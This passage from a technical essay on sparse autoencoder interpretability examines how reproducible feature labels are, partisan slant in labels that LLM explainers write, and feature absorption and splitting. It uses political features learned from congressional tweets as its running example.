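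A low ICC doesn't make the scores useless, because averaging several draws reduces the noise. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of m runs:

reliability = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Pythia's ICC for detection was 0.18, so averaging five draws would give a reliability of 0.52, and averaging fourteen would give 0.75. Averaging does not help if the ICC is zero, as it was for simulation.

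If the first result is poor, the researcher can run two more tests to find where the noise comes from. One scores a single label on five sets of passages, and the other scores five labels on a single set. The researcher can then repeat the check with another explainer and another corpus.

Van der Ben and colleagues also list what every paper should report. For this project, the entries might be:

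| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, September 2016 to February 2023 |
| Sampling | Ten activating passages for the explainer, from the 100 strongest |
| Draws | Five, with scores averaged |
| Explainer | The model's name and exact version |
| Stability | ICC for each score, and the number of features that the top-ten lists share |

The list omits the scorer and the choice of silent passages. Anyone labelling political features should add both.

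### Whether the features come back after retraining

The stability check repeats the labelling of one SAE, but a second SAE can learn different features because training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in those starting numbers and found that they shared just 30 percent of their features.

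More recent results are better, at least for small models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent recurred in 5 percent or fewer. The unstable features fired less often, and their labels more often described surface patterns such as parts of words.

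Unstable features may still carry real information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features, taken together, occupied much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so the SAEs may have divided the same information in different ways. For example, one SAE might have separate features for attacks on Biden and attacks on Democratic spending, while another might divide the same tweets into personal attacks and attacks on policy. Both sets of labels could be accurate without showing how the model itself organises political criticism.

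Checking whether features recur can also reveal a problem that label scores don't show. Heap and colleagues found that labels for models with random weights can score well, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, few features were stable.

Whether features recur also depends on how many fire at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that on Pythia-70M, 64 percent of features recurred across three runs when 64 fired at a time, 56 percent when 128 did, and only 3 percent when 256 did. They could also predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur. The best single predictor was having close neighbours in the dictionary, though they had expected isolated features to be more stable. This could help people who can't retrain an SAE, but Lim and colleagues tested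 it only on small models.

Letting more features fire at once can make them respond less consistently, even without retraining. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded passages without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features still fired. For rare features in GPT-2 SAEs, the share that still fired fell from 65 to 50 percent as the number active at once rose from 32 to 128. This is a particular problem for stance labels, which imply that a feature responds to a position however the speaker phrases it.

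Features need a lot of training text to become reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. Features that matched only loosely could have unrelated labels, such as medical topics in one SAE and mathematical expressions in the other.

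Assuming about 50 tokens per tweet, Tam's tweets contain roughly 10 million tokens, which is near the bottom of that range. The set-ups differ too much to apply the 2 percent figure directly, but it is a reason to doubt that all of Tam's political features would reappear if the SAE were retrained. Before concluding that Llama has a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, a researcher could train two or three more SAEs on the same tweets, look for a close match to feature 9036 in each, and check that the match fires on the same tweets.

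## Checking whether the label carries the explainer's own framing

A label can score well in every run and still be slanted, because the explainer has the same tendencies each time. Suppose it labels one feature "partisan attacks on President Biden" and another "criticism of President Trump's economic record", although the tweets behind both are equally harsh. An auditor comparing the labels will conclude that the model represents Republicans as aggressive and Democrats as reasonable, when the difference comes from the explainer. For practical purposes, a label is slanted if the explainer would have worded it differently had the same text come from the other side.

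### How framing gets into a label

Slant can enter in at least five ways. The labels in the table are invented.

| Source of the slant | Slanted label | Plainer label |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded or euphemistic words | "Voter suppression" | "Support for voter identification laws" |
| One side named, the other treated as neutral | "Conservative views on guns", next to "gun safety" | "Opposition to gun control", next to "support for gun control" |
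| Party inferred from a name | "Republican attacks on Hillary Clinton" | "Criticism of Hillary Clinton" |
| Home-country categories applied abroad | "Liberal policies", for speeches by Australia's Liberal Party | "Lower taxes and less regulation" |
| Vagueness about politics | "Discussion of abortion" | "Opposition to abortion" |

Readers can see the slant in the gun labels only by reading them together. If the explainer names only one side, a search for the other side, such as "progressive", finds nothing, and the model seems to have partisan features on only one side. Criticism of Clinton doesn't reveal the critic's party, since Bernie Sanders's supporters criticised her too. Australia's Liberal Party is centre-right, so many American readers would take "liberal policies" to mean the opposite of what the speeches support.

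Vagueness is the hardest flaw to notice, because a label like "discussion of abortion" is true of every passage the explainer saw. But it fits passages from the other side of the debate equally well.

### What happens when models label political text

Nobody appears to have tested whether explainers slant the labels of SAE features. The closest evidence comes from language models that annotate political text, which is a similar but different task.

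Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, measured how much a party's name changes the annotation. They used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, without the original party names. They gave each model every statement five times, once with no party name and once with each of four party names, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and asked whether the statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They ran the whole task ten times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no party name.

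| Party named | "Positive" answers | "Negative" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The centre-right People's Party made the answers slightly more negative, but the effect was clear only in analyses that allowed for differences between statements.

The experiment repeats one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer ran on ten human coders in 2018. The coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway models more than people. In the analysis that matches the human one, the Greens' name made a "positive" answer about 46 points more likely for models and 22 points more likely for people. Some of that gap may arise because models answer more consistently, which makes any effect stand out more. The 46-point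 figure comes from a different analysis than the figures in the table, so it isn't comparable with them.

Using the party's name is sometimes reasonable. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and knowing the speaker helps a reader interpret it. There is less reason to use the name in an explainer's label, which is meant to describe what makes the feature fire, because the feature may fire on that sentence whoever says it. Repeated runs wouldn't expose the problem, since the two Llama models gave nearly the same answers all ten times.

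Later studies found a similar pattern with politicians' names. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 names into 450 news sentences and asked seven models how positive each sentence was about the politician. The models gave more positive answers for politicians on the left and in the centre than for those on the right and far right, although the name should have made no difference.

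A larger audit found that this effect is small but regular. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 models on sentences naming 984 politicians, where the wording alone settled the answer. For example, a sentence about undisclosed business ties describes a conflict of interest whoever has them. On a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the scores that different names get in the same sentence, left-wing and centrist names averaged 0.040 and right-wing names −0.052. A gap of 0.09 would seldom change a single answer, but it is about as large as the typical spread between individual politicians' averages (Cohen's d = 0.96), so it could add up over a dictionary of labels. On the leadership task, however, far-right names scored slightly higher than the rest.

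Models can also judge a text by what they expect its author to believe. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements. When the prompt described the author as "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent when the author was "a person" to 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. An explainer that reasoned this way could describe a Republican's call for gun control as opposition to gun control.

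Some evidence suggests that an explainer's labels may also be too vague. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models classify 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neutral. The dataset's reference labels classified 67.5 percent as against. Zephyr classified 27.9 percent that way, and Mistral and Qwen each classified 43.9 percent that way, with too many tweets labeled neutral. Adding instructions about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1 percent, while letting it reason first raised the figure to 53.9 percent. All three models are small by current standards, so a stronger explainer may do better, but a prompt that asks an explainer to be careful with political content could make its labels less informative.

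Applying any of this to SAE labels is an inference. Explainers are often the same kinds of model, and they have more room for slant because they choose their own words instead of picking from a list. But an explainer sees dozens of passages at once, with the important tokens marked, and that evidence may outweigh a single name. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) offers some indirect support for the inference. It examined systems that turn a model's activity directly into words, and found that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge more than the target model's. An ordinary explainer reads passages instead of activity, but it can also fill gaps from its own knowledge.

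### The wording of Tam's labels

Tam's hand-written labels are no evidence about explainers, but they show how much the wording can vary for the same tweets.

| Feature | Party of top tweets | *The Amplifying Mirror* | *The Neutral Mask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Republican | "anti-administration rhetoric" | "anti-Biden attack rhetoric" |
| 27699 | Republican | No separate description | "Republican opposition framing" |
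| 27872 | Republican | No separate description | "crime and inflation framing" |
| 19268 | Democratic | "voting rights and democracy framing" | "progressive legislative advocacy" |
| 12677 | Democratic | No separate description | "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns" |

In *The Neutral Mask*, the labels for the Republican features all use "rhetoric" or "framing", while the labels for both Democratic features use "advocacy". "Rhetoric" and "framing" draw attention to technique, whereas "advocacy" suggests a cause. "Social justice" is also a phrase that supporters use more than opponents do.

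The descriptions could easily have used the opposite framing. Tam reports that the tweets behind feature 9036 concern the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy. "Conservative advocacy on taxes, borders, free speech and energy" might fit them just as well, and "opposition to Republican voting laws" might fit feature 19268.

The earlier paper's wording is more even, with "rhetoric" for a Republican feature and "framing" for a Democratic one. But its description of feature 19268 uses "voting rights", the usual Democratic term in a dispute that Republicans tend to describe as one about election integrity. The later description, "progressive legislative advocacy", avoids that term but drops the topic, so someone searching for features about elections would miss this one.

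The labels may differ because the tweets themselves differ. Republicans were in opposition from January 2021, so "Republican opposition framing" may be literally correct for tweets attacking Biden. This is a good defence of each label on its own, but it explains the whole pattern less well, because Democrats were out of the White House for four years of the period and Republicans for only about two and a half. Unless most of the tweets date from the later years, they should include plenty of Democratic attacks on Trump.

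But none of the five features is an anti-Trump counterpart to 9036, so we can't know whether Tam would have called one "attack rhetoric" as well. Tam did use "high-conflict rhetoric" for feature 7612, which fires on both parties. The wording is therefore weak evidence of slant. A fairer test would be to give readers from both parties the thirty tweets for each feature, without labels, and see whether they also reserve "advocacy" for one side.

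### Why a good score doesn't rule out slant

Scoring checks which passages a label fits, so it can't detect slant that is only in the label's tone. "Attacks on Biden" and "criticism of Biden" fit nearly the same tweets, so they will get nearly the same score.

If the explainer's slant changes which passages fit a label, the label's score should drop, but it may not if the scorer shares the explainer's associations. Suppose a feature fires on tweets about border security from both parties, but the explainer labels it "Republican rhetoric". A scorer that associates border security with Republicans will still accept the border tweets and reject most tweets about health care, so the label will score well. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that a language model used to rate the political lean of news articles linked immigration and crime with Republicans, and climate change and women's healthcare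 with Democrats, regardless of what the articles argued.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is free of slant, because the models may share one. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because their political leanings differed. They rated texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The judges agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), and they gave a text meant to be balanced an average of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a left-wing text and −62.3 for a right-wing one. Either the judges shared a slant or the "balanced" text did lean left, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

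Comparing models' labels with people's can sometimes reveal a pattern that the models share. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used four language-model set-ups to identify anti-immigrant comments on German parties' TikTok videos. All four found a higher rate under videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD, while human crowd workers found roughly similar rates for every party. The CDU/CSU's videos often dealt with migration, so the models may have been reacting to the topic.

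Explainers may share slants of this kind because their developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *IssueBench* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned toward Democratic voters' positions on a set of 20 issues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases, and use several scores as a further check. But those scores also depend on language models, so they could have the same biases.

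### Swapping the party names

The most direct test is to swap the party names in the activating examples and ask the explainer for a new label. "Biden" becomes "Trump" and "Democrats" becomes "Republicans", while the rest of the text, the marked tokens and the listed activation strengths stay the same. The aim is to see how the explainer reacts when only the names change, so the edited passages should not be run through the model under study, which would test whether the feature itself depends on party.

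In a hypothetical test, a researcher takes 100 features that fire on criticism of a politician from the other party. The real critics are Republicans for half the features and Democrats for the other half. The explainer labels each feature twice, once from the real passages and once from the same passages with the parties swapped. A person then reads the labels with all names and parties blanked out and marks each as hostile ("attacks", "smears") or plain ("criticism", "concerns").

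| | Hostile label when the critic is a Democrat | Plain label when the critic is a Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile label when the critic is a Republican** | 30 | 24 |
| **Plain label when the critic is a Republican** | 8 | 38 |

The explainer used hostile wording for 54 features when the critics were Republicans and for 38 when the same words came from Democrats. Switching the party changed the tone for 32 features, and the Republican version was the hostile one for 24 of them. If party made no difference, those 32 should split about evenly between the parties, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000.

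The researcher should also label the unchanged passages a second time. If 14 labels change tone, seven in each direction, then nearly half of the 32 changes could be ordinary variation. But because that variation is evenly split, it wouldn't explain the 16-point gap. Clumsy editing wouldn't explain the gap either, because each party's column contains equal numbers of real and edited passages.

Some swaps produce implausible text, and the explainer may react to the implausibility instead of the party. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. A language model played voters with different values and judged every post under each leader's name and with no name. On a scale from −1 to 1, naming the socialist Sánchez or the conservative Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming the radical-right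 Abascal lowered it by 0.19. But 46 percent of the posts were implausible under at least one name, since a post that speaks for the government can come only from Sánchez. Support fell by 0.07 to 0.09 when the name was the true author's and by 0.15 to 0.23 when it was implausible, although the two groups contained different posts. A swap test on SAE labels should therefore report plausible and implausible swaps separately.

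A swap also can't detect slant that stays the same whoever is speaking. An explainer that always calls gun control "gun safety" will do so under either party's name. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses three model judges that may have a political lean, but it assumes the lean is roughly constant and compares only the changes between conditions, so a constant lean would cancel out. That is reasonable for measuring a change, but a fair label also has to be free of constant slant.

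### Hiding the names and changing the explainer

The next test replaces names with placeholders or invented ones. If the new label still mentions a party, the explainer must have inferred it from the topic or the style. Each author's recorded party can show whether that inference is right. Asking another language model to check it would be circular. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) makes the same objection to using model-written ideology scores to study models' bias. That audit scored politicians by their parties' ideologies instead.

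Hiding names helps only partly. In the 2025 study by Elbouanani and colleagues, using invented names made the models' answers more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, but some inconsistency remained. The text can also reveal the speaker's side. Without any names, the model in Yeste and colleagues' experiment gave Sánchez's posts an average score of 0.47 and Abascal's −0.35, a much larger difference than any name produced. If a feature does respond to Biden's name, its label should include the name, so a label written without names is useful for comparison but shouldn't automatically replace the original.

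A third test uses explainers from different developers and countries. Kim and colleagues' three explainers all came from American companies, as do both models behind the Neuronpedia pairs discussed earlier. Adding a Chinese and a French model would make a shared slant less likely but wouldn't rule it out. In the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, models from the United States, China, Canada and France all showed the same pattern of lower scores for right-wing names. Prompting in Chinese or Russian shrank the biases by more than half but didn't reverse them. Disagreement between explainers is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows which labels need a closer look.

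The scorer should also come from a different developer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had a Qwen model write labels and a Mistral model score them, then swapped the roles. If the label "Republican rhetoric" scores well with one scorer and badly with another, the first scorer may have supplied an association the label doesn't state.

### Trying a neutral rewording

A fourth test is to score a plainer version of the label on the same passages as the original. For feature 9036, "criticism of President Biden" could replace "anti-Biden attack rhetoric". If the two score about the same across several draws, the loaded words add nothing and the plainer label is better.

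If the original label scores higher, its strong words may be accurate. The feature might fire on insults but not on polite disagreement, in which case "criticism" is too broad. The test passages should include mild and harsh criticism of Biden, and equally harsh criticism of Trump. For "Republican rhetoric", they should include Democrats calling for stricter border enforcement, because a scorer that relies on the usual association of that position with Republicans will make mistakes on them.

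The rewording should also be specific enough to keep the stance. "Opposition to abortion" is a better replacement for "attacks on abortion rights" than "discussion of abortion", which removes the stance along with the loaded phrase.

### Asking people from both parties

The last test is the most expensive, so it is best saved for labels that an audit will rely on or that did badly on the earlier tests. At least two Republicans and two Democrats read each feature's activating examples, with names hidden, and write their own labels before seeing the explainer's, so that it doesn't sway them. Hiding the names matters because the Austrian coders reacted to party names too.

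Each coder then says whether the explainer's label is accurate and whether its wording is fair to the people who wrote the passages. With two coders from each party, the researcher can compare disagreement between the parties with disagreement within them. If the two Democrats disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the Republicans, the label is probably unclear rather than slanted. If both Republicans object to "attack rhetoric" and both Democrats accept it, the researcher should look for wording that all four accept, such as "harsh criticism of President Biden".

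For a corpus from another country, the coders should be supporters of that country's parties. An American Democrat and an American Republican could both misread "liberal" in an Australian speech, so their agreement would not be evidence that an Australian would accept the label.

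## Finding a politician or party that is spread over many features

Even a fair and accurate label describes only one feature, and a dictionary may spread a party or a politician over several. Suppose an auditor searches for "Republican politicians" and finds a feature with that label. It fires on text about Mitch McConnell, Nikki Haley and Ted Cruz, but not Donald Trump. Any current language model can name Trump's party, so the information must be elsewhere in the dictionary, probably under a label that doesn't mention Republicans.

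### Splitting, absorption and features that are merely narrow

A feature might miss a text that seems to belong to it for several reasons. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate on some of its own cases because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature can also just be narrow. The labels in this table are invented.

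| Pattern | What the dictionary contains | What fires on a text about Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | "Republican senators", and a "Republican politicians" feature without gaps | "Republican politicians" |
| Splitting | "Republican senators", "Republican governors" and "Republican presidents", with no general feature | "Republican presidents" |
| Absorption | "Republican politicians" and "Donald Trump" | "Donald Trump" only |

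A better label can fix the problem of a narrow feature, because a reader who sees "Republican senators" knows what the feature leaves out. The gaps that absorption causes are harder to describe, because they depend on which other features are in the dictionary, and nothing in the text explains them.

The best-known case of splitting comes from Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the dictionary with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Splitting is often harmless because the pieces are easy to recognise. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two features for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower case. But when a party is split over several features, they are easy to recognise only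 if their labels mention the party, and many automatic labels for political features name just a topic.

A politician also has to be mentioned often enough to get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature when it appears about once in every N tokens, or slightly less often, where N is the number of features that ever fire. Margaret Thatcher and Abraham Lincoln both have features in the 4-million dictionary. But even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. If the rule holds for a dictionary the size of Tam's (32,768 features), a politician would need about one mention in every 33,000 tokens, or roughly 300 mentions in Tam's tweets, for an even chance of getting a feature. The model can still represent a less prominent senator through a combination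 of features, such as "Republican", "senator" and "Idaho".

### Why training silences the general feature

Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Almost every text about Donald Trump is also about a Republican politician. Training penalizes two active features more than one, so it can fold the "Republican politician" direction into the Trump feature and leave the general feature off on texts about Trump.

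The proof by Chanin and colleagues makes this precise. Let g be the direction for Republican politicians and t the direction for whatever is specific to Trump. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. A text about any other Republican has the activity g, and a text about Trump has the activity g + t. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much absorption there is:

| Feature | Encoder row | Direction |
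|---|---|---|
| Republican politicians | g − δt | g |
| Donald Trump | t | t + δg |

On a text about another Republican, the general feature has strength 1 and the Trump feature has strength 0, so the reconstruction is g, which is exact. On a text about Trump, the strengths are:

general feature: (g − δt) · (g + t) = 1 − δ

Trump feature: t · (g + t) = 1

The reconstruction is then (1 − δ)g + (t + δg) = g + t, which is also exact for any δ. Minimizing reconstruction error during training therefore does not determine the value of δ.

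Sparsity does give it a reason. In an invented set of 1,000 mentions of Republican politicians, 300 are of Trump. Each mention of Trump costs 2 − δ in total strength and each of the others costs 1, so the total is:

300 × (2 − δ) + 700 = 1,300 − 300δ

Without absorption the cost is 1,300. With full absorption it is 1,000, and the general feature is silent on every mention of Trump.

Some SAEs, including those of Templeton and colleagues, multiply each strength by the length of the feature's direction, so the Trump feature can't lower the total just by having a longer direction. Absorption still lowers the total, from 1,300 to about 1,124, because the combined direction has length √2, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate features. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another feature, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues also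 saw absorption in a TopK simulation.

The proof covers only this family of weights, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In simulations, training did find them. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of them occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one without affecting the other two.

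This can happen even when the two concepts overlap imperfectly, as they do for Trump, since plenty of text about him concerns hotels or television and predates his presidency. In another simulation, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general feature fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present and at 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone. A real "Republican politicians" feature might likewise fire weakly on Trump, and an explainer given only the strongest passages would then get none about him.

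The pressure for sparsity can also work the other way and leave individual politicians without features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which members of a family collapse into one shared direction. If k members are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, using one family feature is cheaper than using k separate features when the price of an active feature exceeds:

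α² × k / (k − 1)

This is because the family feature saves k − 1 active features but adds an error of kα². If a text names three Republican senators and α is 0.5, the threshold for the penalty per active feature is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. Above that threshold, the dictionary does better with "Republican senators" alone. The formula predicted the penalty at which this switch occurred to within 15 percent in all 30 of Zhang and colleagues' simulated settings.

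### How a label with a large gap can score well

In the invented example, the general feature fires on 700 of the 1,000 mentions, so its label, "Republican politicians", has a recall of 0.70. The missing 300 would hardly affect the detection score, because all the positive examples used in detection come from the 700 mentions where the feature fires.

Suppose the scorer accepts 97 of 100 activating passages and rejects 99 of 100 silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Passages that mention Trump can appear only among the silent ones, and the scorer will wrongly accept them. If 1 in 200 passages of ordinary web text mentions Trump, a sample of 100 silent passages will contain an average of 0.5 that do, which lowers the expected score by about 0.0025.

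The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues would probably miss the gap as well. It generates new passages similar to the activating ones, and since none of the activating passages mention Trump, the new ones are unlikely to either.

Hard negatives are a better test. If 30 of the 100 silent passages were about Trump, the score would fall to about 0.83. The label "Republican politicians other than Trump" would score well and correctly describe when the feature fires. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the model doesn't group Trump with other Republicans, even though the Trump feature includes the party direction.

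### Measuring absorption with first letters

Nobody seems to have measured absorption for politicians or parties. Chanin and colleagues studied a much simpler concept, the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then trained a probe to identify the letter from the model's activity on that word, and looked for SAE features that also identified it. Some features did this fairly well, but no SAE matched the probe.

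Feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction overlapped with the probe's direction for S only about a fifth as much as 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore supplying the first letter, which a label like "the word 'short'" wouldn't suggest.

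To count such cases, they first find the main features for a letter, allowing for more than one if the letter has split. They add features to a small classifier one at a time and keep each one that raises F1 by more than 0.03. Then they collect the words on which all the main features are silent but the probe is right. A word counts as a case of absorption if one feature affects the answer clearly more than any other (by at least 1.0 on their scale) and its direction overlaps with the probe's (a cosine similarity above 0.025). The rate is:

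absorption rate = cases of absorption / words the probe identifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and their own for small Qwen and Llama models. The absorption rate rose as dictionaries grew and as fewer features were active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a dictionary of 65,536 features with about 40 active per token.

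These rates probably understate the problem, because the measure ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it produces the answer. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the switching-off step with a measure of how much of the probe's direction a feature supplies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar measure and extends the test from letters to families of concepts, so it could be used for parties. It counts full absorption when the main features do not fire and a single other feature supplies at least 40 percent of the direction.

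First letters have little to do with politics, and the closest published case involves names. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In the dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on Lily and Sue, which had their own features. A party's feature could stop firing on its best-known members in the same way. A few politicians get much of the coverage, so two or three absorbing features could remove a large share of the party's mentions.

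### Why no dictionary size is the right one

A smaller dictionary would have fewer specific features to absorb the general one, but it would also miss more features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

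They first added features one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

Larger dictionaries also contained features that combined several features of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE on the first one's directions. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A Trump feature might break down into "Republican", "president" and "property developer", though nobody appears to have published that test.

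Combined features are a particular risk in politics, where any party can be paired with any issue. With two parties and ten issues, a dictionary could have 12 features, one for each party and each issue, and use two on every text. It could instead have 20 features, such as "Republicans on immigration", and use only one at a time. The sparsity rule favours the second arrangement, which has no feature for either party. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the related point that when a feature splits, the missing general category may be the one the model uses.

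Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues did find many features of small dictionaries again in larger ones, so the choice of size isn't completely arbitrary. But in the derivation above, absorption changes only the general feature's firing and leaves its direction g the same. Finding the same direction in a larger dictionary therefore doesn't show that the feature still fires on the same politicians. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

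### Features that mix correlated concepts

A feature can also contain part of a concept that its label doesn't mention. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this to dictionaries that are too small to give two related concepts a feature each. If a feature represented only one of the concepts, the other would not be reconstructed at all, so training reduces the total error by mixing some of the second concept into the first one's feature. A small dictionary's "Republican politicians" feature might therefore partly represent Trump in particular, because he accounts for so many of the mentions. This hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, so shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption makes hedging worse.

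One of their simulations may also help explain why Tam's constant, b, lies on the Republican side. When a concept had no feature of its own, the constant took on that concept's direction, in proportion to how often the concept occurred. If congressional tweets contain common partisan habits that no feature in Tam's dictionary represents, the constant could have absorbed some of them, but nobody has tested this.

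Letting too few features fire at once causes similar mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated data in which 11 concepts were present on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 features at a time. Its features were mixtures, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right features and the same limit. Training under that limit therefore favors mixed features over the correct ones. The mixtures combine concepts that tend to occur together, as well as concepts that tend to exclude each other, but with the sign reversed for the latter.

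The reversed sign matters for parties because Republican attack lines and Democratic policy advocacy seldom appear in the same tweet. If too few features are active, the direction for Democratic advocacy could include a little of the opposite of Republican attacks, and the feature would look more partisan than its tweets are. Adding that direction to the model's activity would then also subtract some of the direction for Republican attacks, which isn't in the label. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixing explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAE features.

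In their tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features were most useful for classifying text when about 200 fired per token. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and Tam's uses 64, but 64 may not be too low for Tam's model and corpus, which are different. Lim and colleagues found that raising the number too far can make features less reproducible. A useful check is to train SAEs at several settings and compare how much their feature directions overlap on average. A sharp rise in overlap at the lowest settings suggests that the SAE is mixing concepts within features. The check is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

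### Matryoshka SAEs

The most developed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested parts and require each part to reconstruct the activity without help from the features outside it:

error = Σ (squared distance between x and the reconstruction from the first m features)

The sum runs over several values of m, which were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in the main experiment. Suppose "Republican politicians" is among the first 2,048 features and "Donald Trump" comes later. When m is 2,048, the first 2,048 features have to supply the party direction on a text about Trump without the later feature, so silencing the general feature would increase the error.

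| About 40 features active per token | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activity explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

These are large gains with modest drawbacks. The two kinds of SAE also scored similarly when a language model used labels to predict where features fire, even though their absorption rates differed by a factor of ten. This is good evidence that label scores don't detect absorption.

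A less obvious drawback is that the inner parts are small dictionaries, so they suffer from hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the inner parts less weight in training. When each part counted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, the SAE did better on most tests than a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, but some absorption and hedging remained.

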